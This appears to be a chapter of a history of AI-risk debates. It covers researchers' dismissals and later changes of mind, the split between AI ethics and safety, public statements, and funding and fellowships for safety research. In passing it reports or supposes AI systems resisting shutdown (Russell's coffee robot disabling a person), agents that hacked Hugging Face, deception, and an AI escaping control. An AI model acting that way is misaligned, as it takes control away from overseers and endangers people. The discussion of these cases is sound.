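While students were sending the first safety papers to workshops, some of the best-known people in machine learning were telling reporters that there was nothing to worry about. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had all publicly warned about AI within months of *Superintelligence* being published, and journalists wanted to hear from people who built the systems. Most of the researchers they quoted thought the warnings were mistaken, or at least far too early.

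### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google Brain and was by then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People still repeat the comparison, which he made in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, a February 2015 interview. He said that pollution might kill people on Mars one day, but nobody could usefully do anything about it yet, and that evil machines might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Higginbotham reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016) that Ng used the line again at a San Francisco conference. In a written answer, *Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, Ng added that people had not even landed on the planet.

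Ng's evidence was machine translation. Programs had been trained on more paired English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but they translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng inferred that human learning works very differently and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms". He was right that neural networks learn inefficiently, but an inefficient learner can still become quite capable if it is trained on enough text, which is roughly how companies later built language models.

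Ng also saw no path to conscious machines. This was a better answer to the *Terminator* films than to Wiener, whose argument did not depend on consciousness. Ng's remark that he did not know how to work on the problem productively was harder to dismiss. In early 2015 a student could find few experiments to run, and Amodei and colleagues did not publish their list until sixteen months later.

Yoshua Bengio, too, thought outsiders were overestimating the field. Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, asked him whether an AI might start improving itself and become hard to control. Bengio answered that machines learned slowly, from millions of examples and in very specialised ways, and that researchers were struggling to make them slightly less stupid. He wanted people to discuss the consequences of AI, but he worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs.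 Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, said machines were decades from matching human intelligence (Castellanos, 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*).

### Intelligence without a will

Other critics thought the warnings rested on a false picture of intelligence. *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, who had sat on the AAAI panel of 2008–09. Etzioni complained that people confused intelligence with autonomy, when a computer could be very clever without forming goals of its own.

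LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador developed this argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American. Animals evolved an instinct to survive, and some social animals, including humans, also evolved a drive to dominate. Intelligence helps an animal achieve such goals but does not supply them. Orangutans, for example, are among the most intelligent animals, but they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance. Because AI systems do not evolve by natural selection, LeCun and Zador saw no reason for them to seek power, and expected them to pursue whatever goals people set.

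Bostrom would have agreed with much of this, because his orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals. The disagreement was over what follows from an ordinary goal, and Stuart Russell argued about this with LeCun in a public exchange on Facebook that October. He imagined a robot that earns a reward only for fetching coffee. If the reward is 1 and there is a chance p that somebody will switch the robot off on the way, its expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves that person alone. If it can disable the person first without losing any reward, its expected reward is 1. A robot that maximises its expected reward will therefore disable the person however small p is, even if it has no survival instinct.

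LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to stay on once it had delivered the coffee. He thought only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and he expected people to add more when they noticed bad behaviour. In Russell's example, a penalty larger than p for disabling anyone would solve the problem. But the designers have to think of that penalty in advance, as they do for every vase in the office, or the machine has to let them add it later. LeCun assumed that machines would improve gradually enough for people to keep correcting them, while Russell worried about a machine that could prevent the correction. The coffee example cannot show whether anyone will build such a machine.

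### Etzioni's survey

In March 2016 Etzioni also surveyed 193 AAAI fellows, people with a long record of contributions to the field. AAAI sent them a single question on his behalf: when would "we" achieve superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it? According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* as evidence that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat.

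The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in the same magazine, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that the survey had not asked about threats. Russell had taken the survey himself and answered "more than 25 years". Three-quarters of the fellows expected superintelligence eventually, and Dafoe and Russell wrote that a danger more than 25 years away can still deserve attention, as climate change does. Bostrom had asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers about the effects of human-level AI. Only 29 replied, and more than half of them saw at least a 15% chance that the effects would be bad or extremely bad.

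Dafoe and Russell also warned against relying on experts who said something would never happen. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow in his article who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he still thought scientists should judge the risk from data. His own data came only from established researchers and could not show whether their students agreed.

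### How worried juniors answered

Outside the news media, the usual response was milder. Krueger remembers telling people at conferences that he worked on stopping AI from taking over and killing everyone. They would say that was cool and tell him about their own work on computer vision or some other topic. If he asked whether they were worried too, most said not really. He felt they were politely changing the subject, as they might with a member of a cult.

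Krueger was more hopeful at the time than this memory suggests. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* (V_V, 2016), he wrote that he had discussed the subject with Bengio several times, and that the views of Bengio, LeCun and Ng had all shifted. He saw "tremendous progress" in the field's attitude, though he doubted it would be fast enough. In the same discussion, Steinhardt objected to sorting such people into sides, saying their opinions were too nuanced for that.

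Worried researchers' basic reply to the argument that advanced AI was still far off was that preparation takes time. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) called for work to begin, even though its two writers expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. They thought making it safe would probably take several decades of research and international coordination. On this view, a researcher could accept Ng's scepticism about the next decade or two without accepting his conclusion.

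Matthew Rahtz, who had become interested in AI only two years earlier, worried more about how the dismissals were affecting the field. Rahtz (2017), in *Truth in the ‘Killer Robots’ Angle?*, thought machines with human-level abilities were a long way off but might arrive in his lifetime. He quoted Mustafa Suleyman, who had founded DeepMind with Legg and Demis Hassabis, telling an audience in 2015 that talk of a superintelligent machine making its own decisions was absurd. Rahtz understood why researchers felt defensive after so many newspaper articles about the Terminator. But he feared that safety research would come to seem silly, that few talented people would join it, and that those who built AI would ignore its results. He recommended grants, and university courses on the wider effects of AI.

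Senior researchers worried about reputation too, for the opposite reason. *Brains, real and metaphorical* quotes LeCun saying that AI had gone through several winters "because people claimed things they couldn't deliver". Predictions of superintelligence, even frightening ones, could raise expectations that the field would again fail to meet. Ng thought they also hid a real problem, and said at Stanford in 2017 that hype about evil AI was being used to "whitewash" the loss of jobs (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). LeCun and Ng had good grounds for these concerns, but the concerns don't show that the warnings were false.

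Etzioni kept up his criticism, and in 2018 *The New York Times* reported that he had called worry about superintelligence "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers*, a blog post written in response, treats the dispute mainly as a failure of communication. Machine-learning researchers think of themselves as scientists and are likely to scoff at philosophers who call their work dangerous. The post therefore recommends research on problems that people can test immediately, and lists *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the work on human preferences as examples.

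By 2023 Krueger was an assistant professor with ten years in the field, and he had become less patient with other researchers. *Facing AI extinction* attributed their attitude mainly to culture and history. He argued that researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded because earlier generations had promised so much and failed. He also found that many of them did not know the arguments they were rejecting. In one of his examples, which does not require a machine with a will of its own, many people might switch on a system that had a 99% chance of making them enormously rich and a 1% chance of escaping their control and killing everyone.

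### The people AI harms now

Some younger researchers agreed that machine learning was dangerous but thought the talk of extinction was part of the problem. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, and Timnit Gebru, who had finished her doctorate at Stanford the year before, tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Companies were already selling these programs, so people could see the failure without speculating about future machines.

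Buolamwini and Gebru's study became one of the best-known works of the AI ethics community, whose members work mainly on present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and concentrated power. Gebru later co-led an AI ethics team at Google. She lost that job in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, which she had written with the linguist Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and others. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

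Gebru published an essay in *Wired* in December 2022, soon after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. She argued that wealthy donors had spent heavily to prevent an imagined catastrophe, and that some of this money had helped companies race to build the systems they called dangerous. Meanwhile, she argued, those systems harmed people who had little say in the matter. Her claim about the money had some basis, since Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

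Émile Torres, a philosopher who had once worked on existential risk, made a related criticism of longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority. Bostrom had calculated in 2013 that if at least 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives. Torres objected that almost any present injustice seems trivial next to numbers like these, and that accepting the calculation gives people an excuse to neglect those who are poor or oppressed today.

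Gebru and Torres combined their arguments in a 2024 paper on what they called the "TESCREAL bundle", an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They traced the ambition to build general-purpose superhuman machines back through these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They also argued that people can test whether a bridge or a medical device is safe because it has a defined purpose and defined conditions of use, and that nobody can do this for a machine that is supposed to do everything. They therefore wanted researchers to build systems with limited, well-specified tasks.

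Gebru and Torres's history is partly right, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky both came out of the transhumanist mailing lists. But Wiener did not, and an argument's origins do not show that it is wrong. Worry about extinction also does not depend on counting people who might live in a million years. If there were a 1% chance that AI would kill everyone alive today, the expected toll would be about 80 million deaths. The force of that calculation depends on whether 1% is a sensible estimate, and many people in AI ethics regard any such number as invented. Many people who fear extinction would welcome Gebru and Torres's engineering argument, because it is a case against building superintelligence.

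Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether concern about extinction distracts people from other harms. Their three survey experiments, published in 2025, had more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. The experiments covered public opinion, however, and a foundation or university department with one post to fill still has to choose between the two kinds of risk.

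Lawmakers have sometimes addressed both the present harms of AI and the risks of more advanced systems. Constantin (2026) points out in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that a single recital of the European Union's AI Act covers disinformation and major accidents as well as loss of control and models that copy themselves. The same recital also mentions harmful bias and discrimination.

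The two kinds of harm can also have the same cause. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting program that had learned to mark down applications containing the word "women's". The program had learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men. Its developers wanted to find good employees but had trained it to find people who resembled past applicants. OpenAI's racing boat failed for a similar reason. People in AI ethics would also ask who decided what a good employee was and whether the applicants had any say.

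### How little the two communities work together

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured how far apart the AI safety and ethics communities had grown in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published from 2020 to 2025, then used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, by 20,690 authors. About 45% of the selected papers contained only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms, and 9.5% both.

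They then mapped which authors had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. In 83.1% of collaborations, both authors belonged to the same community. Of all pairs with one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were within five steps of each other, counting each co-authorship link as one step. If the safety and ethics labels had been assigned at random over the same network, the figure would have been 21.5%.

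Roytburg and Miller also concluded that contact between the groups depends on very few people, because 58% of the shortest paths between them ran through the best-connected 1% of authors. But the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were randomly shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from how scientists collaborate in general, not from a quarrel between safety and ethics. The keywords are also a poor guide to worry about extinction, because a researcher who studies how networks cope with noisy data counts as working on safety whether or not that person agrees with Bostrom.

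Papers on AI ethics and AI safety have more in common than their lists of co-authors suggest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers with those of 1,780 safety papers. Words like "injustice" and "recourse" appeared almost only in the ethics papers, and "catastrophic" and "backdoor" almost only in the safety papers. But both sets of papers dealt with systems that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and data that changes after training. The two sets have become more alike over the years, mostly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that some of the recent convergence may come from scientists writing with the same AI tools.

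They also found that hostile exchanges, especially on social media, confuse newcomers and can put them off. A student who wants to work on both subjects may have to choose a supervisor, a conference and a funder from one side. The division also affects who counts as an expert. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Mitchell complained that a large survey of AI researchers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

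### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

In 2018 Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning. Five years later, Hinton and Bengio were warning that the technology could cause a catastrophe.

Hinton had never been as relaxed as Ng. At a meeting in London in 2015, he told Bostrom that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070 and that he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. *The New Yorker* reported that when Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He already thought the outcome might be bad, so in 2023 he mainly changed his view of when human-level AI would arrive.

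Hinton left Google that May, at 75, to speak freely. He explained that the human brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had perhaps one trillion, yet a model held far more facts than any person. He concluded that its learning method might be better than the brain's. Thousands of copies of one model can also train on different text and then combine the changes to their connections, so every copy gains what any of them has learned. People have to pass on their knowledge slowly, in words. He had once expected machines more intelligent than people to be 30 to 50 years away, and now guessed five to 20 years, without much confidence. When CBS asked whether AI might wipe out humanity, he answered, "That's not inconceivable," according to Digital Trends.

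Bengio changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT appeared. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and was shocked that a machine could already converse so fluently. Like Hinton, he now considered five to 20 years plausible. He saw that companies were competing to build more capable systems and nobody knew how to make sure such systems would do what people wanted. According to Digital Trends, he did not think the AI of 2023 posed an existential risk, but he thought more advanced versions could be "catastrophic" and found "too much uncertainty" about the next few years.

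Bengio has also given personal reasons. He thought about his children and his young grandson, and whether they would have a future. He admitted that wanting to feel good about his own work had made it easier to ignore the danger. Krueger had already pressed the argument on him in the Montreal email thread and in later conversations. Krueger recalls that Bengio soon went from calling the worry nonsense to accepting it as a valid concern for a few specialists. Nobody can say how much this contributed to the later change, but Bengio already knew the argument when ChatGPT appeared. Hinton's explanations have centred on his own comparison of brains and machines.

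The main speakers at the Hinton Lectures have been younger researchers: Steinhardt in 2024, Owain Evans in 2025 and Christiano in 2026. All three had worked on AI risk for years while Hinton still thought the danger was distant.

The conversions of Hinton and Bengio complicate the idea that worry about AI belongs mainly to the young. Hinton began his research in the 1970s and Bengio in the 1980s, while Russell was already a professor when most of his later allies were children. Ng, by contrast, finished his doctorate in the early 2000s, and Gebru began her career after 2012. LeCun is within a few years of Bengio in age and worked on the same methods for decades, yet he disagrees with him. Famous examples are also weak evidence of how common each view is at any age, because newspapers report the opinions of Turing Award winners and not those of little-known older professors.

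Age may still have affected when people began to worry. Krueger and Christiano knew the argument before they entered machine learning and had careers to defend, whereas Bengio took it seriously only after three decades of research. A doctoral student also needs less courage to express concern once the most famous person in the field has come to share it.

### The public statements of 2023 and 2025

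The conversions took place during a series of public appeals, whose demands became stronger than those in the cautious open letter of 2015.

| Date | Organiser | Request |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war |
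| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable, and strong public support |

OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week before the pause letter. Bengio, Russell and Musk signed, and the total later passed 30,000 signatures, but no leading company paused. Hinton, who was still at Google, did not sign. Neither did LeCun, who rejected the letter's premise and joined Ng in a public discussion of why they thought a pause was a bad idea. The letter cited work by Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and a fourth co-author of the language-model paper, but they objected that it directed attention to hypothetical machines and away from companies that were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. They wanted regulation that would make companies disclose how they build their systems.

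Krueger, then at Cambridge, had the idea for the May statement and took it to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, had finished his doctorate at Berkeley the year before and had led the work on the MATH and MMLU tests. The statement was one sentence of 22 words, including "extinction", and was signed by Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It had few details to dispute. It also committed signatories to very little, so executives could sign it and go on training larger models.

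The statement of October 2025 was harder for the companies to accept, because it called on them to stop pursuing a goal that several had announced. Hinton and Bengio signed again, along with people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. The three company heads who had signed in 2023 did not. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government for the means to slow development deliberately, a less drastic request.

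### LeCun and Ng in 2026

LeCun has not changed his mind. He called existential fears "preposterous" while he was still at Meta, as TIME's *Yann LeCun* records, and he has since founded AMI Labs. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about an incident that July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He blamed OpenAI's poor security and said the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do". Samuel gave Wiener much the same answer in 1960, and it missed Wiener's point. LeCun considers such incidents entirely preventable, but people who fear loss of control are concerned that a leading AI company failed to prevent this one.

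Ng still calls the warnings science fiction. In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher's public resignation set off new alarm, he said the industry was stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation. Constantin notes that Ng made a similar accusation to a United States Senate forum in December 2023, where he put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century at about one in ten million. Christiano's estimate of the chance of an AI takeover in the next year alone is a million times higher, though a takeover need not kill everyone.

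In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answered accusations like Ng's by arguing that experts with no ties to the large companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. Legg is one such leader, since he wrote his thesis two years before he co-founded DeepMind. This rules out the idea that companies invented the worry, but a sincere belief can still be useful to a business, for instance if it leads to rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. Even the sceptics disagree about whether the warnings help the companies. LeCun told Forlini that Amodei's and Altman's predictions of extinction were the worst marketing campaign imaginable.

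In Seoul on 12 October, LeCun argued against slowing AI development. He said that progress happens gradually across many fields, so no machine will suddenly appear with the power to rule humanity. According to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he also said that today's AI mostly reproduces knowledge people have already gathered, except in mathematics and software development. People who expect an intelligence explosion would point to that exception, because AI research is largely mathematics and software.

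## Grants, fellowships and student groups

LeCun, Ng and Hinton argued about AI risk mostly through newspapers and public lectures, while a few rich donors paid to raise the question with students before they chose a career. This is called field-building in the AI safety community, the network of researchers, funders, forums and institutes that work on severe risks from advanced AI. By 2026 a student could go from a free book to a salaried job through the community's clubs, courses and fellowships.

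### The donors

For years, donors gave little to work on AI risk. Jaan Tallinn, who had supported the Singularity Institute, kept giving, and the Future of Life Institute awarded about $7 million in grants in 2015. Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has been the largest donor since then. It gave about $1.2 million to technical safety research in 2015 and about $82 million in 2021.

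*The Washington Post* examined this spending in July 2023. Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had written that in 2016 people had little status or money to gain by focusing on the risks of AI. According to the *Post*, the foundation therefore set out to build a pipeline of young people who would join leading companies and press for change from inside. The *Post* put the cost at nearly half a billion dollars. An Open Philanthropy employee replied online that this was a fair figure for all the foundation's AI spending over eight years, but that less than 5% had gone to student groups and courses. That is at most $25 million, or about $3 million a year.

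Another large donor, the FTX Future Fund, lasted less than a year. It gave an estimated $32 million to AI safety in 2022 before the FTX exchange collapsed that November, and some recipients later had to pay the money back. Open Philanthropy continued making grants and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reported that Coefficient Giving had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for much more powerful AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

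Both main donors have had ties to companies that build the technology they worry about. Tallinn invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round, and Karnofsky's wife and brother-in-law co-founded Anthropic. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly chapter on these donors, discusses the tension between funding safety and helping leading companies advance. It also finds that the donors focus unusually heavily on technical problems, such as explaining what happens inside a model, and neglect social ones. A donor who wants to prevent a future catastrophe can count papers and trained researchers but gets little feedback about whether the money is working, whereas a malaria charity can count cases of malaria.

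### 80,000 Hours and the campus clubs

The career service 80,000 Hours judges a problem by its scale, by how few people already work on it, and by how much an extra person could achieve. For years, AI risk scored well on the first two criteria because the possible loss was enormous and only a few hundred people worked on it full-time. The organisation offers individual advice, a podcast and a job board, and in 2025 it made advanced AI its main focus.

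Most students encountered the subject at their own universities. In 2018 Paul Edwards, who had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, helped start a Stanford course for first-year students on preventing human extinction. He taught it with Steve Luby, a professor of medicine. Edwards expected students to worry about AI surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but some were more worried that machines would become as intelligent as people and destroy humanity. Open Philanthropy later gave the two more than $1.5 million to launch the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which supports student research and holds an annual conference.

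Gabriel Mukobi, a Stanford computer science student, took longer to persuade. According to the *Post*, he first heard during a gap year in the pandemic that AI might wipe out humanity. He found this hard to believe and cared mostly about animal welfare at the time. He then joined Stanford's effective altruism club, and by 2022 AI was advancing so quickly that the warnings seemed to be coming true.

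That summer Mukobi founded Stanford AI Alignment. He announced it with a drawing of a tree. The soil was a broad group of students, and the most promising of them would rise through the roots into the trunk. Because some people considered the field disreputable, he planned to "prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". His email to student mailing lists offered free bubble tea and a seminar for course credit, and mentioned human extinction but not effective altruism. About 100 students had completed the club's discussion courses by July 2023.

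Similar clubs had appeared on about 20 American and European campuses in a year and a half, including Harvard and MIT. They taught machine learning, lent or gave away books, and helped members find jobs at AI companies and safety organisations. Open Philanthropy paid many of the organisers through a fellowship worth up to $80,000 a year, with up to $100,000 more for a club's expenses. An Open Philanthropy employee said that only someone who took a year off to organise full-time in an expensive city could receive the $80,000, and that most grants were far smaller. One American organiser's budget was about $7,500: $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books, $200 for online services and $3,000 for a yearly retreat.

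The movement's reputation sometimes caused trouble for the clubs. In January 2023 an old message by Bostrom surfaced in which he called Black people less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Mukobi, who identifies as biracial, blamed Bostrom rather than the movement, and his club stopped giving away *Superintelligence*.

### An online course, a bootcamp and a fellowship

Students who finish a discussion course like Mukobi's and want a career in AI safety often go on to an online course from BlueDot Impact, a British non-profit. It started in 2021 as reading groups at Cambridge, because its founders wanted to work on AI safety and could not find out where to begin. Its courses now take 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks. Beginners can start with a free 90-minute course, and people changing careers can apply for a grant.

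BlueDot says it has trained more than 7,000 people, up from an earlier count of 2,000, and that hundreds of them now work at Anthropic, DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute. "Hundreds" could be from about 3% to 14% of the total. Some may have worked there before taking a course, since BlueDot already mentioned graduates at major AI companies when it gave the earlier count. BlueDot also teaches biosecurity, so not all 7,000 studied AI.

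The student now knows the arguments but may not know how to build or examine a language model. ARENA, a five-week bootcamp in London, teaches these skills. Participants work in pairs, first on neural networks and then on interpretability, reinforcement learning and tests of what models can do. They spend one day building GPT-2 from scratch. The last week is for a project and career advice. The programme pays for travel, food and accommodation.

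ARENA received 571 applications for its May–June course, up from about 370 for the previous course (ARENA, 2026). It made 30 or 35 offers (its report gives both numbers), and 26 people finished. Applicants take a coding test and an interview, and ARENA prefers people likely to work on safety rather than on AI in general. It therefore advertises narrowly, on the 80,000 Hours job board and in other places where readers already know the subject.

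ARENA participants estimated that their skill in reinforcement learning rose from 3.0 to 6.0 out of 10 during the course, and their skill in evaluating language models from 3.7 to 7.3. Their confidence that technical safety was the right career for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7. At the end, six had full-time jobs lined up in the field, but all six had received their offers before the course began. Six more were applying for particular jobs, two of them thanks to contacts made during the course. ARENA clearly teaches people a good deal in a short time, but these results are little evidence that it gets them jobs they would not otherwise have had.

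The most sought-after step is MATS, which pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher for ten to twelve weeks, usually in Berkeley or London. It grew out of the Stanford initiative that Luby and Edwards launched. Mentors come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and independent research groups. In the summer of 2026, MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 of computing, housing and meals. For the round that starts in January 2027, it has raised the stipend to $19,200 and the computing budget to $24,000. If it again takes about 120 people, stipends and computing alone will cost more than $5 million.

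MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) follows the 2,203 people who applied for the summer round. A language model first screened out about 200 who clearly fell short. Language models then graded the rest. For experimental work, which attracted most of the applicants, the grades went into a formula:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

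MATS counted the research grade in full for people with directly relevant experience but multiplied it by 0.6 for those whose experience was distant from the project. If each grade runs from 0 to 1, a particle physicist with perfect grades could score at most 0.80. Across all subjects, 804 people reached the stage of applying to individual mentors, who ranked 189 of them. MATS offered places to 126, or 5.7% of all initial applicants, and put the other 63 ranked applicants on a waiting list.

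According to MATS, 75% of the people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. About one in ten has co-founded an organisation, such as Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. But mentors choose only one applicant in 17, and the people they choose would probably have done well anyway. In a 2025 survey with 123 replies, 32 former fellows said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a reference from their mentor (MATS, 2026). The people who replied were disproportionately successful, so MATS treats the results as an upper limit on its effect.

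Few people take all of these steps in order. Eight of the 26 people who finished ARENA's summer course had already worked or held fellowships in AI safety. The steps suit people who can leave home for a couple of months, which favours the young. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a 14-week part-time course for engineers and researchers who cannot interrupt a job or leave their families. Older people also want to join, and *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field. Many of ARENA's latest participants were doctoral students or postdocs from fields such as epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics, while earlier courses had drawn more heavily on mid-career software engineers. Someone can therefore be a beginner in AI safety at 40, and a good part of the apparent generational difference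 may arise because younger people can more easily spend ten weeks in Berkeley.

### How many jobs there are

Stephen McAleese has made the best-known estimate of how many people work on AI safety. In 2022 he put the number at about 400 full-time workers, 300 in technical research and 100 in policy, advocacy and similar work. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* raised the total to about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in the other areas.

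He used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, visited their websites, and estimated how many people at each one worked on safety. His technical list has 70 organisations, about three-quarters of them founded in 2021 or later. It includes large companies such as Anthropic (40 safety researchers) and OpenAI (15), as well as Harvard's student club, which he counted as the equivalent of five full-time workers. He found that the number of technical workers had grown by about 21% a year.

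One reader, who does technical safety research at a university, soon objected that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. This leaves out many academics and most Chinese institutes. Another reader worked at a Cambridge centre that McAleese had credited with 25 people, and thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. McAleese largely accepted both criticisms. His list also includes Apart Research twice, as well as the AI Now Institute, which works mostly on corporate power and present harms. The estimate is good enough to show that the field grew quickly from a very small base, but the total depends heavily on what counts as safety work.

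A shortage of jobs may also explain why the fellowships are so competitive. At 21% a year, a field of 620 technical workers would add about 130 in the following year. MATS alone trains nearly that many in one round, and it has moved from two rounds a year to three (MATS, 2026). Unless the organisations have started to hire much faster, or more of the jobs are at companies and universities that McAleese missed, many trained people will not find work in the field.

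### Ahmed and colleagues' study

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed, then a researcher at Princeton, began studying the AI safety community with four colleagues. She had noticed its members at AI events as a graduate student at Berkeley. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that they were tightly knit but outside the mainstream, and that she wanted to see what would happen when FTX's money reached them. The study appeared in the journal *First Monday* in 2024 as *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*.

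Ahmed and colleagues describe an "epistemic community", a group whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. They looked at four places where this happens:

1. **Web forums and career advice.** People find the arguments on sites such as LessWrong, meet others who accept them, and learn from services like 80,000 Hours which jobs would help.
2. **Forecasting.** Members publish probabilities for when powerful AI will arrive and how badly it might go, and use them to decide what is urgent.
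3. **Safety research.** Members write papers and often discuss them on the same forums.
4. **Prize competitions.** Donors choose a question and pay for the best answers, which also attracts newcomers.

Their main claim is that building a community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. An alarming forecast on a forum gives a student a reason to apply for a fellowship. The fellow writes a paper, which makes the field look better established and helps it raise money for more fellowships. Some of the new fellows write the next forecasts. Members take their views with them when they move into companies, universities and government.

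A donor can invite criticism and still favour critics who share its way of reasoning. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million to anyone who could substantially change its estimates of when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. The offer was generous, but sceptics had to argue in probabilities and the fund decided who won, so a critic who thought such numbers were meaningless had little chance.

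*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes an ethnography of forums, forecasting sites and competitions. Ethnography is a good way to learn how a group works, but it cannot measure how many people worried only because the group persuaded them. Ahmed also told Hendrix that computer science professors had accepted FTX grants to buy time off from teaching without asking about the ideas behind the money. Others told her that they disagreed with some of effective altruism's ideas but liked the community. She had seen people on the forums advise each other not to mention the connection. Mukobi's email to Stanford students, which left out effective altruism, fits that observation.

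Before FTX collapsed, Ahmed asked her co-authors why their work would matter if the whole community dissolved within a year. The community lost one of its largest donors in the collapse, yet it grew, which is some evidence that members did not stay only for the money. But ChatGPT came out in the same month, and Open Philanthropy was still giving, so nobody can tell how the community would have done without either.

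Much of what Ahmed and colleagues describe happens in every science. Physicists also train students whose papers help to win grants. But physicists have to convince referees and colleagues who don't depend on the same donors and friends, which critics of AI safety argue its researchers often don't have to do.

### Cut off from the universities

Edwards noticed that Stanford's students were learning from online forums, where authors revised their posts in response to comments. He liked the clear writing but told the *Post* that the forums had become an "alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out".

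Transformer found the same problem among professional researchers. Many safety researchers publish first on LessWrong or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Even people who work on alignment for a living have to win the trust of existing members to join the Forum. Krueger had asked colleagues outside universities why they did not submit papers to the usual conferences. Some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, while others said they did not know how to write such papers or were too busy.

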